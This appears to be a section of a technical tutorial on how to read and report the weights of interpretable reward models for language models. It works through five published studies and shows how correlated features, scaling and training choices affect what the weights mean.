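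A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with non-negative weights. It also reports the worst-case weights, so the designer can see which mistakes in the proxy would hurt the policy most. These weights are chosen to be unfavourable, so they are not estimates of what anybody values. In tests that included traffic control and pandemic policy, both versions had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy. But the linear version lost some of its advantage when the true reward contained features missing in training, such as the political cost of pandemic rules. Liu and colleagues also note that there is no principled way to choose r when the true reward is unknown.

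### How to report a weight

A weight needs its unit, the features held fixed, the single-feature association and the results of any tests, including tests that nobody has done. For the detail-and-length reward, a report based on 1,000 pairs could put it like this:

With detail held fixed, an answer that is one standard deviation longer scores 0.21 lower, although annotators chose longer answers more often overall (correlation 0.50). The weight on length was negative in more than 99 per cent of resamples but positive under a squared penalty of 0.1. We have not yet asked annotators to compare answers that differ only in length.

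## Apply the steps to published reward weights

Several research groups have published the weights of rewards that score language model responses. Some groups designed the features by hand, and others used a model to find features in the data. In all five cases below, the weights support a narrower reading than the feature names suggest.

### One list of features, two scorers

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) designed 14 features by hand in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. One is the length of the response. For each of the other 13, a language model scores the response from 1 to 10 on a question such as whether it is factually correct. The weights below come from HH-RLHF, a public data set in which people chose the better of two responses from an AI assistant. Go and colleagues sampled 20,000 comparisons, standardised each feature and fitted a logistic regression to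 the feature differences, with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. They did this once with scores from GPT-3.5 and once with scores from Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Feature | Meaning of a high score | Weight with GPT-3.5 | Weight with Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | very helpful | 0.246 | 0.037 |
| Enough detail | very detailed | 0.235 | 0.244 |
| Factuality | fully correct | 0.187 | 0.227 |
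| Readability | very easy to read | 0.184 | −0.120 |
| Length | more text | 0.101 | 0.075 |
| Specificity | very specific | 0.094 | 0.106 |
| Biased | not biased at all | 0.086 | 0.178 |
| Relevance | very relevant | 0.071 | −0.056 |
| Easy to understand | very easy to understand | 0.069 | 0.124 |
| Fails to consider context | takes context into account | 0.043 | 0.420 |
| Too long | not too long | 0.016 | 0.081 |
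| Repetitive | not repetitive | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| Intent | understands the user's intent | −0.008 | 0.024 |
| Fails to consider individual preferences | takes preferences into account | −0.056 | −0.042 |

Five of the names describe a fault, but a high score means the fault is absent. The weight of 0.420 on "fails to consider context" therefore rewards responses that do consider it. The wording could also cause scoring errors. The question in the prompt is whether a response is biased, but 10 is defined as not biased at all, so a model that scored by the question alone would reverse the feature. GPT-3.5 seems to have followed the definitions, since it usually gave fuller answers higher context scores than one-word answers in the printed examples. The paper includes no such examples for Flan-T5.

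Go and colleagues read each weight as the importance of its feature for predicting people's judgements. They describe the order of the weights as generally consistent between the two scorers, except for a few features. The printed weights support this only weakly, because the rank correlation between the two columns is about 0.27, and readability, relevance and intent change sign. Both columns describe choices from the same data set, so the differences are evidence about the scorers and the fits, but provide little evidence about what people wanted.

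Readability has a weight of −0.120, while "easy to understand" has a weight of +0.124 in the same column. The two qualities are nearly the same, so their scores probably rise together. A response that is one standard deviation higher on both gains only 0.004, so the minus sign is poor evidence that people dislike readable responses.

Helpfulness has the largest weight with GPT-3.5 and almost none (0.037) with Flan-T5. Go and colleagues generated 16 responses to each prompt, selected the one with the highest reward and had another language model, Claude 2, compare it with a random one of the 16. The selected response won 70.7 per cent of the time when the reward was Flan-T5's helpfulness score alone, compared with 74.2 per cent when it used all 14 features. Helpfulness alone therefore carries most of the useful information, and its weight is small because the other features carry much of the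 same information. Go and colleagues also plotted the correlations between the features and found most of them positive. They suggest that this overlap may be why six features did slightly better than 14 (75.4 per cent), but the standard errors are 3 to 4 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

Standardising the features also affects the order of their weights. The printed feature values suggest that one point on the ten-point scale is about 0.35 standard deviations for helpfulness and 0.49 for detail. With GPT-3.5's scores, one more point adds about 0.086 to the reward for helpfulness and 0.116 for detail, so detail has the larger effect per point even though helpfulness has the larger standardised weight.

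The order can change again within a particular comparison. Asked what one can create with Java programming, one response explains in a sentence that Java is a language for making applications, and the other says only "Robots". Multiplying GPT-3.5's weights by the feature differences gives

- factuality: 0.187 × 2.26 = 0.42
- enough detail: 0.235 × 0.99 = 0.23
- helpfulness: 0.246 × 0.70 = 0.17

Factuality contributed most to this prediction although its weight is only the third largest.

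The weights on detail and factuality are the best supported, because they are positive and of similar size with both scorers. With the other features held fixed, people more often chose the response that the scorer rated as more detailed or more factual. The factuality label needs some caution, because GPT-3.5 gave an above-average factuality score to a printed response that says a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" painted the Mona Lisa in the late 18th century. Go and colleagues repeated the Flan-T5 experiment with paraphrased questions, and the win rate of 71.7 per cent was not significantly different from the original. They do not report the weights from that fit, so the check supports the model's choice of responses more than any interpretation of its weights.

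### Discovered features for detail and length

Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, replaced the designer with an automatic procedure:

1. Show the language model GPT-4o a response beside five others and ask for five features that distinguish it. Repeat this for 1,000 preferred responses.
2. Group similar suggestions, keep one from each group and drop those present in fewer than 5 per cent of the responses.
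3. Add features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most helps another language model to predict the text of the responses.

They extracted 50 features in this way from HH-RLHF and another 50 from SHP, a data set of Reddit replies ranked by users' votes. GPT-4 then scored each response from 1 to 10 on each feature, and a linear model learned the weights from the preferences. The extraction procedure does not involve predicting which response people preferred, so it can pick up features that help describe the text but hardly matter for judging it. For example, the HH-RLHF list includes "lacks detailed descriptions of olive oil benefits".

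Among the ten largest weights for the Reddit data are +0.170 for "is longer and more detailed" and −0.172 for "provides minimal detail and context". The low end of the first scale is "is brief and lacks detail", and the low end of the second is "provides comprehensive detail and context". The scales are therefore close to being mirror images. If the standardised scores were exact mirror images, a response one standard deviation higher on the first would be one lower on the second, and its reward would rise by

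0.170 + 0.172 = 0.342

The data would determine only this total. Weights of 0.342 and 0 would fit equally well, and so would 0.5 and 0.158, which would make the weight on minimal detail positive. A squared penalty would produce the even split, 0.171 and −0.171, and the published weights are very close to those values. The real scores are unlikely to be exact mirror images, and Bravansky and colleagues do not report their correlation.

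This also affects the ranking of the features. Bravansky and colleagues use the weights to identify the most influential features, and the largest weight for Reddit is 0.217, for conveying surprise. But the combined effect of detail could be as large as 0.342. A feature's absence from the top ten is equally hard to interpret. The HH-RLHF list contains both "is longer and more detailed" and "is longer and more comprehensive". Neither is in the top ten, perhaps because they share their effect with each other and with "provides detailed explanations and examples", which has a weight of 0.197. Another possible reason is that, before the fit, Bravansky and colleagues dropped features whose scores had a standard deviation below 1.

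The two Reddit weights have to be read together, and the safest reading is that voters tended to favour replies that GPT-4 rated as more detailed. Increasing the number of features from 14 to 50 raised the model's accuracy in predicting Reddit votes from 65.8 to 67.9 per cent, but its win rate fell from 68.5 to 55 per cent when GPT-4 Turbo judged the responses it selected against random ones.

Hand-made lists also have coding problems. Bravansky and colleagues used Go and colleagues' features for comparison, but the scale they printed for individual preferences is reversed, so a high score means the response ignores the user's preferences. If they scored responses on that scale, a weight of −0.05 on this feature would reward attention to the user's preferences, whereas in the original study it would penalise it.

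Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, discovered features directly from the differences between two responses. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracted one list from the other and trained a sparse autoencoder on the result. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes its input with a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Theirs had 32 features, with about four active per pair. A language model named each feature after reading five pairs in which it was strong. Another model then judged 300 other pairs using only the name, and the researchers kept the feature only if those judgements correlated significantly with its values. The weight therefore applies to the numerical feature, and the name is an approximate description of it.

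To estimate what people preferred, Movva and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each feature, with the difference in word count as the only other variable. They also converted each result into a change in win rate, which compares pairs where the response has more of the feature than its rival with pairs where it has less. These are some of the results from their analysis of seven data sets:

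| Data set | Feature | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | concise, direct advice without extra elaboration | +31% |
| Reddit | long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote | +29% |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Community Alignment | narrative prose instead of lists | −48% |
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the user's request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14% |

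The two Reddit results can both be true, even though they seem to show that people like replies that are both concise and long. Each fit holds word count fixed, so the +31 per cent cannot measure a liking for short replies and more likely measures directness. Likewise, the +29 per cent concerns detail or anecdote at a given length. Each figure also leaves out pairs in which its feature was inactive, so the two may describe largely different comparisons. For example, a voter could prefer a direct answer to a rambling one and a full explanation to an empty one.

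These estimates control for length but not for other correlated features, so they lie between the single-feature associations and the weights of a joint fit. Movva and colleagues also fitted the ten strongest features together for each of five data sets. Of the 50 features, 47 remained statistically significant, which shows that most of them are not mere duplicates. The paper gives only these counts, so readers cannot tell how much the weights shrank or whether any changed sign.

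### Negative weights on a subject

The −34 per cent on sustainability comes from Community Alignment, a data set in which people compared responses that a language model had written to express different values. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability had little to do with the questions in the examples they inspected. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand to protect the environment. Another wanted help building a website and got advice on choosing a host that uses renewable energy. Movva and colleagues therefore reject indifference to the environment as the main explanation, and they also point out that 75 per cent of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left.

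The examples are stronger evidence than the annotators' politics, since people in the centre or on the left may still differ in how much they care about the environment. Movva and colleagues found that the weight varied significantly with annotators' politics and country. Some of the −34 per cent could therefore reflect annotators' views on the environment, although irrelevance probably explains much of it.

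The model can't account for whether sustainability is relevant to a prompt, because its features describe only the responses. Movva and colleagues tried including the prompt and found that it did not consistently improve predictions. But accuracy over all prompts is a poor test if sustainability is relevant to only a few of them. To find out whether annotators dislike environmental advice in general or only when it is irrelevant, the researchers could ask them to compare responses with and without it, both for questions about cutting energy use and for questions about clothes or websites. If the penalty disappeared for the energy questions, the annotators were objecting to the digression. The weight shows only that responses emphasising sustainability lost more often on this mixture of prompts, after adjusting for length. A reward model that learned this as a general rule could penalise environmental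 advice even when somebody asks for it.

Bravansky and colleagues report a similar weight, −0.122 in HH-RLHF for "focuses on human behavior and nationality", on a scale that runs from ignoring these subjects to analysing them deeply. The negative weight does not show that annotators objected to the subject, let alone to people of any nationality. Some of the conversations contain offensive requests, and a response that discusses a nationality at length may have supplied the requested stereotypes. The printed weights are consistent with either explanation, and the study reports no test that would distinguish them.

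Movva and colleagues also let the weight on prose instead of lists vary between Community Alignment annotators. The average weight was −0.37, meaning that annotators preferred lists overall, but the standard deviation between annotators was 0.42, and an estimated 18 per cent of them preferred prose.

Some annotators had also explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues used a language model to check 5,000 of these explanations. About 60 per cent mentioned at least one of the four features active in that pair, while about a third mentioned at least one of four inactive features. This suggests that the features often correspond to things people noticed. It doesn't test the signs, because Movva and colleagues told the language model to ignore direction. For example, an annotator who praised a discussion of AI would count as a match for the feature "does not discuss AI".

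### Weights on harm and refusal

The signs on safety features differ between data sets. In HH-RLHF, responses that engage with violent or illegal requests lose more often, while in Chatbot Arena, refusals lose more often. The autoencoders were trained separately, so these are different numerical features with similar names. To compare the same features across data sets, Movva and colleagues chose several general ones and had a language model judge them in 10,000 pairs from each data set. Some signs still differed. For example, flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF.

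The Arena result could have a harmless explanation, because people may reasonably vote against a refusal when their request was innocent. Movva and colleagues therefore read the pairs in which the feature was strongest. In these, one response usually refused a toxic request and the other complied, and voters overwhelmingly picked the one that complied. A second feature, avoiding sexual descriptions, lowered the win rate by 14 per cent. This effect persisted when the researchers controlled for refusals and when they removed the 8.8 per cent of pairs that contained an explicit refusal.

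They then reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2 was 46.2 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent without the correction and 25 per cent for guessing. Accuracy on other subjects did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the feature can be used to find choices that make a reward model less safe. We can conclude at most that the voters often preferred compliance with toxic requests in the kind of pair that the researchers inspected. This conclusion does not cover every refusal or explain why they voted that way.

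*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) instead studies what existing reward models have learned to reward. It uses two models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, one not yet trained on HH-RLHF and one already trained on it. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the responses in 160,800 pairs with 19 yes-or-no features. Two were targets, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the paper calls the other 17 spoilers, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. Revel and colleagues then regressed each model's scores on the labels, with a separate constant for each pair to remove the effect of the prompt.

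| Feature | Weight before training on HH-RLHF | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

The features are yes-or-no labels, so one unit is the change from no to yes. In the later model, a response labelled harmless scores on average 2.09 points higher than one labelled harmful, if the prompt and the other labels are the same. Scores ranged from −6.9 to 7.1 in the earlier model and from −8.5 to 6.2 in the later one. These ranges are similar in width, and stretching a scale could not have changed the sign of the harmlessness weight anyway.

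Revel and colleagues conclude that training made the model more sensitive to the target features, and the figures support this. Perhaps the earlier model's −0.85 arose because harmless responses to difficult requests tended to have other qualities that this model scored low and that the 19 labels did not capture. The −0.85 doesn't mean that its developers wanted harmful responses, since they had trained it on summaries, answers to questions and synthetic instructions.

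Revel and colleagues limited correlation by removing every feature with a variance inflation factor above 5. This keeps the weights from becoming extremely imprecise, but their signs can still be reversed, as happens in the detail-and-length example once the factor exceeds 3.3.

These weights come from a regression on 19 labels, so they can only summarise how the reward model, a neural network, scores responses on average. They do not describe the annotators, because the trained model gave the higher score to the response that people had rejected in 26 per cent of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo assigned the labels, so the weight of 2.09 is the reward for what GPT-4 Turbo calls harmless. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in 86 per cent of the pairs that both reward models had scored correctly, but in only 34 per cent of those that both had scored wrongly. Revel and colleagues suggest that the reward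 model and the labeller share a standard of helpfulness and harmlessness that sometimes differs from the annotators' choices.

They also tested the model's sensitivity to style by rewriting responses. Making the tone more positive often increased disagreement with the human choices. This supports their concern about sentiment better than the sentiment weight alone, because they changed the tone on purpose instead of letting it vary along with everything else.

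### Weights without the size of their features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the discovered features into the reward model itself. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activity of a Llama 3 language model, then used the Bradley–Terry model to learn one weight per feature from about 80,000 preference pairs. The larger version has 65,536 features, 192 of which are active for each response. A feature's value, called its activation, is how strongly it is active. GPT-4o named the features from texts that activated them.

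| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +0.000801 |
| Ethical considerations | +0.000706 |
| Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 |
| Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 |

The paper doesn't list activations beside these weights, so we can't tell much from their sizes about how strongly each feature affects the reward. The feature for harmful advice lowers the reward by less than 0.001 if its activation is typically 1, but by 0.877 if it is typically 1,000, which would more than halve a response's odds of being preferred. The small differences between the four weights are equally uninformative, since the feature for calculations could matter ten times as much as the one for ethics if its activations were about nine times as large.

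The training schedule may also have influenced the sizes of the weights. Zhang and colleagues trained for 3 passes through the data in batches of 512, or about 470 steps, with a learning rate of 0.000004. If they used Adam, the optimiser they name for the autoencoder, each step would typically move a weight by at most about the learning rate, so a weight could have moved only about 0.0019 from its starting value in the whole run. A longer run might have produced larger weights from the same preferences.

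The signs are more informative. Zhang and colleagues classified features as positive or negative by whether their activation correlated with human preference, and the signs of the four weights match. This comparison is useful but covers only a few chosen examples. Some of the feature names fit their texts less well. The texts for "derogatory and offensive" include advice to live frugally and use aliases, and one text for "ethical considerations" is an ordinary offer to answer further questions.

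Zhang and colleagues also describe the features as approximately orthogonal, and give this as a reason why changing one weight does not affect unrelated preferences. Changing a weight does leave a response's score unchanged if the weight's feature is inactive in that response. But features with orthogonal directions inside the model can still be active in the same responses, so orthogonality does not rule out the correlation problems that affect the signs and sizes of weights.

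To test whether they could control the reward, the researchers took the feature most specific to safe responses in one data set and multiplied its weight by a constant. On RewardBench 2, scores rose clearly for the preferred responses to safety questions but hardly changed for all other responses, including the rejected ones to the same questions. The feature therefore distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones on new data, which is the paper's strongest result for any single feature. This result shows what the reward function computes, but not how much the annotators valued safety.

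The complete model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained autoencoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the model scored 68.4. The pretrained features clearly help, but a model can score well on the benchmark without features that anyone has reason to think are meaningful.

### Checks made in each study

The table lists the checks that are relevant to the printed weights. "Not reported" means the paper does not give the result, though the researchers may have looked at it.

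| Study | Correlation between features | Scale of the features | Uncertainty of the weights | Tests beyond the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues | Plotted correlations; compared win rates with 1 to 14 features | Standardised | Not reported | Selected the best of several responses; paraphrased the questions |
| Bravansky and colleagues | Grouped similar features before the fit; correlations of the scores not reported | Dropped features with little variation; standardising not reported | Not reported | Selected the best of several responses |
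| Movva and colleagues | Controlled for length; joint fits reported only as counts | Standardised; also gave changes in win rate | Significance tests corrected for the number of features | Read examples; compared features with annotators' explanations; reversed choices and retrained |
| Revel and colleagues | Removed features with a variance inflation factor above 5 | Yes-or-no labels | Error bars and corrected significance tests | Rewrote responses |
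| Zhang and colleagues | Described features as approximately orthogonal | Activations not reported beside the weights | Not reported beside the weights | Changed one weight and compared the scores |
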